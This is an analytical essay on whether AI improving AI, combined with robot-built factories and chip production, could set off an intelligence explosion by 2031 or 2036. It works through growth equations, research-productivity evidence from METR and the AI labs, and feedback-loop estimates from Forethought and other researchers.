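# Will AI joined to industry set off an intelligence explosion? Testing the claim over five and ten years

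## What the claim says and what it assumes

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capabilities, far past human level, caused by AI improving AI. The idea goes back to the early 1960s, and its classic form concerns software programs that write better programs. In a newer version, advanced AI would also run the factories, power plants and robots that supply its chips and electricity, so the intelligence and the means of producing it would both grow ever faster. Some people add that one combined system, or one company, will do all of this.

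Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives the industrial version of the claim in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025. He calls the use of today's AI to build better AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and adds two more loops. In the first, the money that AI earns pays for more infrastructure to run it. In the second, if people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, those robots could mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, which could then build chip plants and data centres. Dayanand, in *Sam Altman predicts AI will soon build robots and data centres*, reports that Altman made the same prediction at a conference in Dubai later that year. But Altman says the singularity "happens bit by bit", and Fortune (2026) describes the essay as a theory of gradual transformation.

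The idea of a single company comes from Elon Musk. His rocket firm SpaceX, which merged with his AI firm xAI in February 2026, calls itself a "vertically integrated innovation engine". A vertically integrated firm owns successive stages of production, such as chip making, data centres and AI models. In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, SpaceX tells investors that owning its computing infrastructure and the rest of the AI stack "eliminates external bottlenecks" and shortens development cycles. It also lists Terafab, a chip-making initiative with the long-term goal of producing a terawatt of computing hardware a year. *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes Musk's merger announcement, which looks ahead to "self-growing bases on the Moon". But companies write prospectuses to sell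 shares, and cheaper, faster model development falls well short of an intelligence explosion. The full claim combines Altman's and Musk's ideas, with Altman's loops running inside something like Musk's company.

### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument as a sequence in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one.

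If we accept the definition, everything up to "still better machines" follows, but "unquestionably" is not justified. We can know that a machine can design a better one without knowing how much better the new machine is or how much work it took. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) identifies the missing factor as diminishing returns, the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find as a field matures.

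An arithmetic example from *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) shows the gap. Suppose a machine starts at an intelligence of 100 and its first redesign adds 50. If every later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the machine goes to 150, 175, then 187.5. It keeps improving forever but never passes 200. If every redesign instead adds 50 percent, the machine reaches about 760 after five redesigns. Good's premises fit both cases. The paper also discusses what Allen and Greaves call the "complexity brake", the possibility that problems may get harder as understanding deepens, even for a researcher who is getting smarter.

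Good did address returns in an earlier version of the argument. Good (1962) supposed that engineers who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would need only a small percentage more money to reach "the baby Newton and better". If so little extra money buys that much more intelligence, the explosion looks plausible, but he asserts the cost without deriving it. Altman's essay has a similar weakness. If AI can do a decade of research in a year, he writes, the rate of progress "will obviously be quite different". That is true, but progress could speed up and then slow down again. Critics have made this point for years, and *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists the thin support for premises about accelerating growth among the main philosophical objections.

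### When growth speeds itself up

Economists handle the missing step with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. If one percent more fertiliser brings half a percent more wheat, the elasticity of wheat with respect to fertiliser is 0.5.

Let $A$ be the level of AI software, with staff and chips held fixed. The pace of improvement, $\dot{A}$, is how much $A$ rises per month. If $\dot{A}$ is proportional to $A^{\varepsilon}$, then $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues separate three cases. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1, the growth rate falls toward zero as the software improves. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising.

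Doubling times, the time a growing quantity takes to double, show the difference best. If the first doubling of $A$ takes 12 months, the first four doublings take this long, in months:

| Elasticity | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

In the bottom row, the doublings speed up so quickly that any number of them fits into about 41 months. Mathematically, $A$ goes to infinity in finite time, which is how Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a milder definition, a growth rate that keeps rising at a sustained proportional rate as the technology improves, and finds that the two definitions cover the same cases in its model. Since nothing physical reaches infinity, an intelligence explosion can only happen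 in the looser sense, in which capabilities rise very fast and end up far past human level.

Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up even if outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, stop growing. For example, a laboratory would have it if each doubling still came sooner than the last after the laboratory stopped adding staff and chips. If a laboratory replaced its staff with AI, sped up once and then slowed down, its acceleration would not be self-sustaining. People often confuse self-sustaining acceleration with full automation of AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues complain that some writers treat full automation as if it guaranteed acceleration.

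In industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity has historically been well below 1, so steady growth has required ever more researchers. AI differs from those industries because its product can help do the research. Better software makes AI more capable, and that AI can then work on improving the software. The strength of this feedback loop adds to whatever elasticity the field already had, but only measurement can show whether the total exceeds 1.

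Testing the claim also requires choosing what to measure, and much of the literature uses effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Ten times the chips, running software three times as efficient, give thirty times the effective compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the computing power in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year and the efficiency of training algorithms about threefold, which together make more than tenfold growth a year. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a matching doubling time of about three months. This growth isn't evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, because much of it came from companies buying more chips each year.

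The industrial half of the claim is called an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth of physical output once machines can build more machines without human labour. A thousand robots would build a thousand more, and the two thousand would then build another two thousand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains that this has not happened so far because machines have always needed people to work alongside them, so each extra machine added less and less output once workers ran short. If AI and dexterous robots could replace almost all skilled labour, that limit would disappear, and growth could continue until natural resources became scarce. The paper forecasts a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots, followed by output that doubles every few years or even every few months.

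Either explosion could in principle happen without the other. Robots with no more than human skill could fill the world with factories, and an intelligence explosion in software could happen entirely in existing data centres. The claim links the two because new factories and power plants would give AI more computing power, and better AI would design better factories.

### One AI, one company or many owners

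"A single combined system" can mean three quite different things, and arguments for one reading often get spent on another.

Good wrote of a machine in the singular, and on the most literal reading one AI does everything, from its own research to directing the mines. The closest thing in SpaceX's plans is Macrohard, a platform it is developing to create a "fully AI-operated software company", which would cover software but not mining.

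The system could instead be one company, with many AI programs and employees under a single owner. SpaceX after the merger is the obvious candidate, but even then Musk's holdings were not one firm. Tesla, his car and robotics company, remained separately listed, and according to Gerut it sold xAI $430 million of battery storage in 2025. Full integration would end sales like this between separate companies.

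On the third reading, the system is a set of linked technologies with many owners. AI developers buy chips from designers such as Nvidia, Nvidia depends on manufacturers such as TSMC, and TSMC buys machines from ASML. If AI speeds up the work at each of these firms, the loop closes through ordinary trade, without a common owner. Altman's view is closer to this reading than to the one-company version. He writes that "the whole industry, not just OpenAI" is building a brain for the world, and he wants superintelligence "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

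The industrial part of the claim is in some tension with the single-company part. Forethought expects an intelligence explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power in the owners of AI chips and algorithms. It expects power to be spread more widely across the industrial base in a full-stack intelligence explosion, which needs AI to improve software, chip technology and chip production together. If that is right, greater dependence on industry would make the explosion harder for one firm to own.

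### The six premises

Taken apart, the claim rests on these:

1. AI work on AI software can sustain acceleration. With staff and chips held constant, better software has to speed up the search for further improvements by more than diminishing returns slow it down. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the loops were not yet strong enough, though they appeared to be strengthening.
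2. Adding chips strengthens the loop. AI would design better chips and help to make more of them, and the extra computing power would produce better AI.
3. Machines can build machines without human labour. This has to cover the whole chain, including mining, transport, construction and repair. A robot factory that depends on human electricians can grow only as fast as the supply of electricians.
4. The loops turn fast enough for the stated horizon. The time it takes to go once round a loop, its generation time, decides how much growth fits between now and the deadline.
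5. No weak link caps the whole. A weak link is a necessary step that does not speed up, and it could be anything from slow experiments to a shortage of data or of human judgement in research.
6. One combined organisation outpaces many. Common ownership has to bring more speed than competition and specialisation do.

The six premises aren't independent, and some versions of the claim don't need all of them, so it would be a mistake to give each a probability and multiply them together. If the first premise holds strongly enough, software can set off an intelligence explosion before any robot has built a chip plant, and industry then extends the explosion without having caused it. If the first premise fails, the second and third may still support the claim. Forethought stresses that a software loop too weak to accelerate alone could still form part of a larger loop that does. So the "joined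 to industry" part of the claim matters most if software alone is not enough.

The claim requires both the fourth and fifth premises, because a loop that is too slow or too constrained will miss the deadline whatever its elasticity. The sixth matters only for the word "one" in the claim, since an explosion could happen across a hundred competing firms, and a single integrated firm could beat all its rivals without an explosion.

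### Why the answer can differ at five and ten years

Counting from December 2026, the five-year horizon ends at the close of 2031 and the ten-year horizon at the close of 2036. An explosion that happens within five years also happens within ten, so the ten-year claim is at least as probable as the five-year claim. How much more probable it is depends on which loop would drive the explosion.

Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, bringing new chip technology into production takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. An explosion in software could therefore begin and end well within five years. One that has to wait for factories could be under way in 2031 without looking unusual. Suppose machines start doubling their own numbers every two years at the end of 2029. By the end of 2031, they will have doubled once. Installed solar capacity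 has doubled about every three years since 1976, based on the totals in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, without being considered an explosion. By the end of 2035, the machines will have doubled three times, to eight times their original number, or more if each generation also learns to build faster.

A late start matters as much as slow cycles. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a century's worth of technological progress in ten years, but the ten years begin only once AI research effort rivals that of humans. The paper also accepts that fixed lags of a few years could delay the surge without preventing it. If AI reaches that starting point in 2030, a forecast of the surge for 2031 will fail, though the same forecast for 2036 may come true.

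If AI systems have been doing nearly all AI research for two years by 2031 and progress has not sped up, that counts heavily against the first premise at both five and ten years. If robots still can't run a mine unaided in 2031, the third premise has failed at five years but could still hold at ten. The years from 2032 to 2036 would be a less favourable time for an explosion to start than the five years before them if growth in computing power slows before the loops can sustain themselves. Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress in algorithms has historically depended on that growth, and that limits on electricity, capital or the growth of the wider economy may slow it.

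## Whether AI research done by AI can keep accelerating

The first premise concerns a loop in which AI improves the software that AI runs on, which could happen entirely inside existing data centres. Economists describe this loop with an equation for the production of ideas, and much of the disagreement is about the size of two exponents in the equation.

### The growth equation

Let $A$ again be the level of AI software, and let $E$ be research effort, meaning the number of researchers, human or artificial, adjusted for how good they are. A standard form of the equation is

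$$\dot{A} = E^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for crowding. If it is 0.5, a laboratory has to quadruple its researchers to double its pace, because many duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find. If it is 0, the next ten percent improvement takes as much effort as the last. If it is 1, each doubling of the software's level halves the percentage rate at which the same researchers improve it.

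If $E$ is fixed and $\beta$ is above 0, growth slows toward zero, and human research teams have sustained growth only by hiring more people. Under full automation, software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so $E$ rises in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate of $A$ becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Growth then slows toward zero if $\lambda$ is smaller than $\beta$, stays exponential if they are equal and accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger. Researchers usually quote the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, which puts the threshold at 1.

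*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with average estimates from three fields of AI research, $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, starting from a doubling of software efficiency every 4.5 months. Each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists, among others, an estimate of $r$ from computer chess of only 0.83. If we use that value and keep $\beta$ the same, each doubling takes about 13 percent longer than the last, and the nine doublings take nearly six years.

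We can't yet tell from the data which of these two futures to expect. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of $r$ for the three fields are between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the fields the 90 percent interval extends well below 1. They also had to use the number of people publishing papers as a proxy for research effort. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates come from years in which companies were buying far more chips. Some gains credited to better software may have depended on those chips, which would make the estimates of $r$ too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make them too low.

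The equation eventually breaks down. If the example with $r$ above 1 continues past the ninth doubling, $A$ reaches infinity after about 19 months. This can't happen in practice, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and chip speeds are limited.

### A condition that applies before full automation

The ratio $r$ describes a laboratory in which AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues wanted a test for laboratories as they are now, with people still doing much of the work. They derive a condition with three factors:

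$$\text{return to research} \times \text{response of research effort to capability} \times \text{response of capability to software efficiency} > 1$$

More efficient software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the laboratory's research effort. That extra effort makes the software more efficient again, though diminishing returns reduce the gain. If a one percent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of more than one percent, the acceleration sustains itself.

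The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, measured over a past period when both rates were steady. Training algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Staff and chips at the leading laboratories have also grown about threefold a year, so the ratio is about 1.

The calibration measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from the results of many benchmarks. Across past models, multiplying training compute by 2.7 has been associated with a gain of about 6.5 points. Doubling software efficiency should have the same effect as doubling compute, so multiplying software efficiency by 2.7 should also add about 6.5 points.

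There is almost no direct evidence on the middle factor, but we can work out how large it would have to be. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. The next point requires about 15 percent more software efficiency, which takes about 15 percent more research effort if the return is 1. If the last point added less than that, the next one will arrive more slowly unless the laboratory adds people or chips.

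Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, provides the only figures to compare with this threshold. Its Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. Fourfold over 16 points comes to about 9 percent a point. To meet the condition, the gain would have had to be roughly twelvefold. (The 15 percent is a continuous rate, so it compounds to more than a reader with a calculator might expect.)

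This is why Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. But their conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, as in one of the estimates they list, the return to research would rise to about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent a point, which the reported 9 percent would exceed. On the other hand, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing that much faster, the return to research is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher. The comparison also mixes two models, since the staff who reported the fourfold gain were using Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8.

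### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

The fourfold gain is the least reliable number in the calculation. According to gentic.news, it comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without it, but nobody measured the output. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions.

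METR had a particular reason to be wary. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR allowed AI tools on a random half of the tasks. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* recounts that the developers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer with AI.

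The slowdown finding is out of date. In a follow-up study, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took developers from the original group 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For newly recruited developers, the saving was 4 percent, again with an interval that included zero. METR thinks that late-2025 AI probably sped up open-source developers, and that the true effect could be much larger among the developers and tasks that dropped out of the experiment. Such dropouts are making experiments, the best way to check what people say about their own productivity, harder to use as the answer becomes more important.

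METR also published a survey of technical workers in May 2026 that asked separately about speed and the value of their work (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The difference makes sense, since AI makes some tasks so quick that people do more of them even when they matter little. A laboratory that measures speed will therefore tend to overestimate how much AI has improved its research.

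Even a correct figure for staff productivity would not show how much faster AI itself improves. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if the uplift were about ten times larger than the one it observed, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough. If research depends heavily on waiting for experiments, the speed-up needed would be closer to fortyfold.

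By autumn 2026, Anthropic's staff put their average gain with the company's best internal model at about twelvefold, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. The calibration also requires a twelvefold gain, but over 16 points, and the models have improved since then. It requires research effort to double within about 4.5 points, which takes less than two months at Anthropic's recent pace of nearly 30 points a year on its own version of the index. If the two indexes have similar scales, a doubling over "a few months" is still too slow, even if the staff's estimates are accurate.

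### How much faster AI research has become

METR gave outsiders their best view of this in November 2026, when it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It had spent about 11 weeks with internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed around 15 staff. The newsletter thezvi quotes the main results at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and it attributes most of the present acceleration to AI. It also saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more data.

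Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR divided the credit between AI and other causes. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

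Benchmark scores can rise faster for reasons other than AI doing AI research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began growing almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI was doing very little AI research. Its analysis of four such measures suggests that the likely reason was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so its 1.9 comes on top of most of that earlier speed-up, but another new training method could have produced a similar jump. Over such short periods, the estimated speed-up also depends heavily on the chosen starting point. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's estimates from April 2026, in which progress had sped up 1.86-fold if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold if it began with Opus 4.6.

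If METR is right that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, the loop could still be below the threshold. At 9 percent a point, one trip round the loop returns 0.59 of the original gain, a second returns 0.34, and the whole series, including the original gain, adds up to 2.4. So if people and chips keep growing at their old rates, a loop that can't sustain itself could eventually more than double the speed of progress and then hold it there. Only a period without new people or chips could show whether the loop sustains itself, and Anthropic's training compute was still growing.

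OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how researchers use AI. By mid-August, coding agents (AI programs that write and run code on their own) were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday in the research organisation. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025.

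These are mostly measures of effort. An agent that spends a night on a dead end still adds to the total, and the company's computing power grew over the same period, which would have raised the number of experiments anyway. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. The trend is still steep. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

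### Whether computing power for experiments runs short

A laboratory with a million AI researchers would still need chips to test its ideas. If more researchers can substitute for more chips, they can make up for a fixed stock of chips by designing better experiments. But if research needs both together, the extra researchers will have to wait for chips to become free.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how easily labour and computing can replace each other in AI research, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in that period. If the companies responded by buying far more computing per employee, the two inputs must be easy to exchange. The measure of this is the elasticity of substitution. A value above 1 means one input can largely replace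 the other, and 0 means extra labour is useless without extra computing.

Their first estimate was 2.58, which would easily allow an explosion in software. They then changed one assumption. Convincing experiments may have to grow as models do, so the second version counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0. In this version, a company with a fixed number of chips can run only a fixed number of large experiments. More efficient algorithms don't help, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and for the final training run in the same proportion.

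Neither estimate deserves much weight. Both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research computing for most of these, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would not matter, but if it changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The true ratio is uncertain. Epoch AI has since estimated that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. The study does establish that continued acceleration depends on whether small experiments can show researchers what will work in large models.

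Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on that point mixed and call for more data. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in ever larger models. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and further research could plausibly improve these predictions. AI may also help choose what to test, since in some situations it already predicts which research ideas will succeed better than human experts do. A fixed stock of chips limits a laboratory less when it has fewer ideas to test and can run smaller tests.

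Gains from better algorithms may also depend on adding chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, saves a lot of computing power in large training runs but only a modest amount in small ones. If most improvements work like this, a laboratory that stopped adding chips would soon have better algorithms than it could use. Cunningham and colleagues take the finding seriously but suggest that laboratories looked for methods that work best at scale because they were buying more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might look for and find different methods.

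Both objections are strongest against an explosion from software alone. They are weaker against the full claim, in which new factories supply more chips, but the software loop would then have to wait for those factories.

### More AI researchers or better ones

In the equations so far, a large number of mediocre researchers can replace a smaller number of excellent ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* rejects this assumption, reasonably arguing that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of one of the people who invented modern language models. Its model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much of that work AI can do with a given amount of computing power.

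An explosion needs both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the same few humans still have to do the tasks that AI can't, which slows down everything else. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of it, so fewer AIs can work on each task.

The paper measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks an AI completes with a 50 percent success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Under the paper's assumptions about how research work is spread over short and long tasks, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work still left to humans. After removing the part of the trend that came from more computing power, the paper estimates a return of 3.45, far above the required 1. The return for efficiency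 is 1.07, only slightly above 1, because the computing power needed for a fixed task has fallen about 2.5-fold a year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold.

In 200,000 simulations with uncertain inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases. The paper warns against treating this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The inputs come from past AI development, and the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so accounting for the objections above would lower the figure. The results depended heavily on the rate of efficiency progress, which makes that rate important to measure. No simulation produced an explosion when the rate was in its slowest fifth, while 85 percent did when it was in its fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

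### Faster at what?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns tasks whose answers a computer can check. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's finding at Anthropic applies to "well specified tasks". An AI that changes training code can run it and see whether it is faster, but an AI with a new idea in biology may have to wait for a slow and noisy laboratory result.

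Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The software loop needs only the narrow kind, so it could accelerate even if AI's ability to manage a building site improved no faster than before. They think the more likely near-term outcome is rapid progress in software and mathematics alongside slow progress in messier work.

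A narrow acceleration may also fade. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, no amount of intelligence can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. If AI speeds up only one of two steps in training a model, the other step soon accounts for most of the cost. METR saw something like this in July 2026, when it paid for agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The returns to spending on human programmers fell much more slowly.

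Narrow progress could still lead to broad progress. An AI that is only good at improving algorithms might discover one that learns from far fewer examples, or one that keeps learning on the job. Either would help with work that has little data and few clear measures of success. Such a discovery matters more to the industrial version of the claim than another doubling of coding speed, because mines and construction sites have no automatic tests.

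## What chip design and chip making add

If AI software can't keep speeding itself up on a fixed stock of chips, it might be able to on a growing one. Forethought describes two feedback loops that could add computing power. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same factories turn out more powerful chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories. AI developers can use the added computing power from both loops to train better AI and run more copies of it, and some of those copies then work on chips.

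### Three loops and their odds

Forethought gives the estimates below for the two chip loops and the software loop, and calls them very rough. Room for growth is how much a loop could multiply effective compute before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | Jobs AI must take over | Chance it accelerates alone | Chance combined with the loops above it | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI researchers | 50% | | About a trillionfold |
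| Chip technology | All computing hardware researchers | 65% | 75% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | All labour for building and running chip factories, including mining and transport | 80% | 90% | About 100,000-fold |

These percentages are conditional on AI having already taken over the jobs in the second column, so they aren't forecasts of an explosion by any date. They also leave out regulation and conflict, which Forethought accepts make the real chances lower.

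The software figure is based on the same kind of evidence as the ratio $r$, which compares doublings of output with doublings of research effort. Chips have a much better record. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. That is about four doublings of investment and twenty of computing power, or nearly five for one. Forethought's estimate is still only 65 percent, because AI would replace only the thinking in this loop, while some of that investment went into other things, and because chips are getting closer to their physical limits.

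The argument for chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which puts the feedback loop right at the threshold, and any improvement in the robots themselves moves it above. Scarce raw materials could bring it back down, although innovation has historically more than made up for shortages.

The feedback loops with the best odds of setting off an intelligence explosion are also the furthest from existing. Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, since AI laboratories can generate the training data themselves. Hardware researchers pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship outside those laboratories, and they have to test their ideas on physical equipment. Chip production also needs advanced robots.

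If the three loops succeeded or failed independently, at least one would accelerate in about 96 percent of cases, before counting any help they gave each other. An estimate of 90 percent makes sense only if they tend to fail together, perhaps because research gets harder in all three areas at once.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, explains the last column of the table. For software, it compares AI with the human brain, which performs about $10^{24}$ calculations over a lifetime of learning. If the first AI to match the best people takes $10^{29}$ calculations to train, the brain is 100,000 times as efficient. Better data and algorithms than the brain's might multiply efficiency by a further ten thousand to ten billion. The trillion in the table is the midpoint, in powers of ten, of the combined range. For chip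 technology, the note uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The limit would allow chips to do about three million times as many calculations per joule as they do now, but Forethought expects only about a 200-fold gain from the present kind of chip. The estimate for chip production depends on energy. AI's share of the world's electricity could grow to 100 times its early-2025 level, and solar power on Earth could raise the energy supply about 3,000-fold.

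The software estimate is close to a guess, but an explosion wouldn't need anything like a trillionfold improvement. In the example from Chan and colleagues in which progress became ten times as fast, software efficiency had risen only about 500-fold. Forethought finds it plausible that software would improve about a thousandfold and stall, and that the chip loops would later start a second, slower surge. It also considers a case in which software never takes off on its own and a full-stack intelligence explosion begins at the pace of 2020 to 2024.

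### How two weak loops can make a strong one

Loops that fade on their own can accelerate together if each one also feeds the other. Take an invented example with two loops, software and chips:

| | If software gets 1% better | If chips get 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of software progress rises by | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| The pace of chip progress rises by | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The 0.7 and the 0.6 are the strengths of the two loops, and because both are below 1, each loop would die out on its own. The two 0.5s are the strengths of the links between them. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let AI researchers run more experiments.

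If software and chips both get 1 percent better, the pace of software progress rises by 1.2 percent (0.7 from software and 0.5 from chips), and the pace of chip progress rises by 1.1 percent. Putting 1.2 and 1.1 through the table in the same way gives 1.39 and 1.26, and the next round gives 1.60 and 1.45. Both numbers soon grow by the same factor each round, about 1.15. This factor is the dominant eigenvalue of the table, treated as a matrix. Like the elasticity of a single loop, it shows that growth accelerates when it is above 1, so these two weak loops together produce a self-sustaining acceleration.

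With cross-links of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the factor is only 0.86, and both kinds of progress slow down. The software loop falls 0.3 short of the threshold and the chip loop 0.4 short, so the system accelerates only if the product of the two cross-links exceeds 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12. If AI transformed chip design but better chips did nothing for AI software, the factor would stay at 0.7, however strong the first link was.

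One of the main objections to the software loop is that AI research needs more chips for large experiments, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggested. If so, software is less likely to accelerate alone. But more chips would then speed up software progress considerably, so even a fairly modest effect of AI on chip production might be enough for the two to accelerate together.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. It models a network of sectors in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning output would go to infinity in finite time, if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

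The matrix depends on workers' share of income, how strongly returns diminish in each technology and the share of tasks that AI has automated. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8 percent would double long-run growth. Automating a task in hardware research counts for several times as much as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns to hardware research have diminished slowly. Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation based on recent AI trends. With software research fully automated and 5 percent of tasks automated elsewhere, output reaches infinity within six years.

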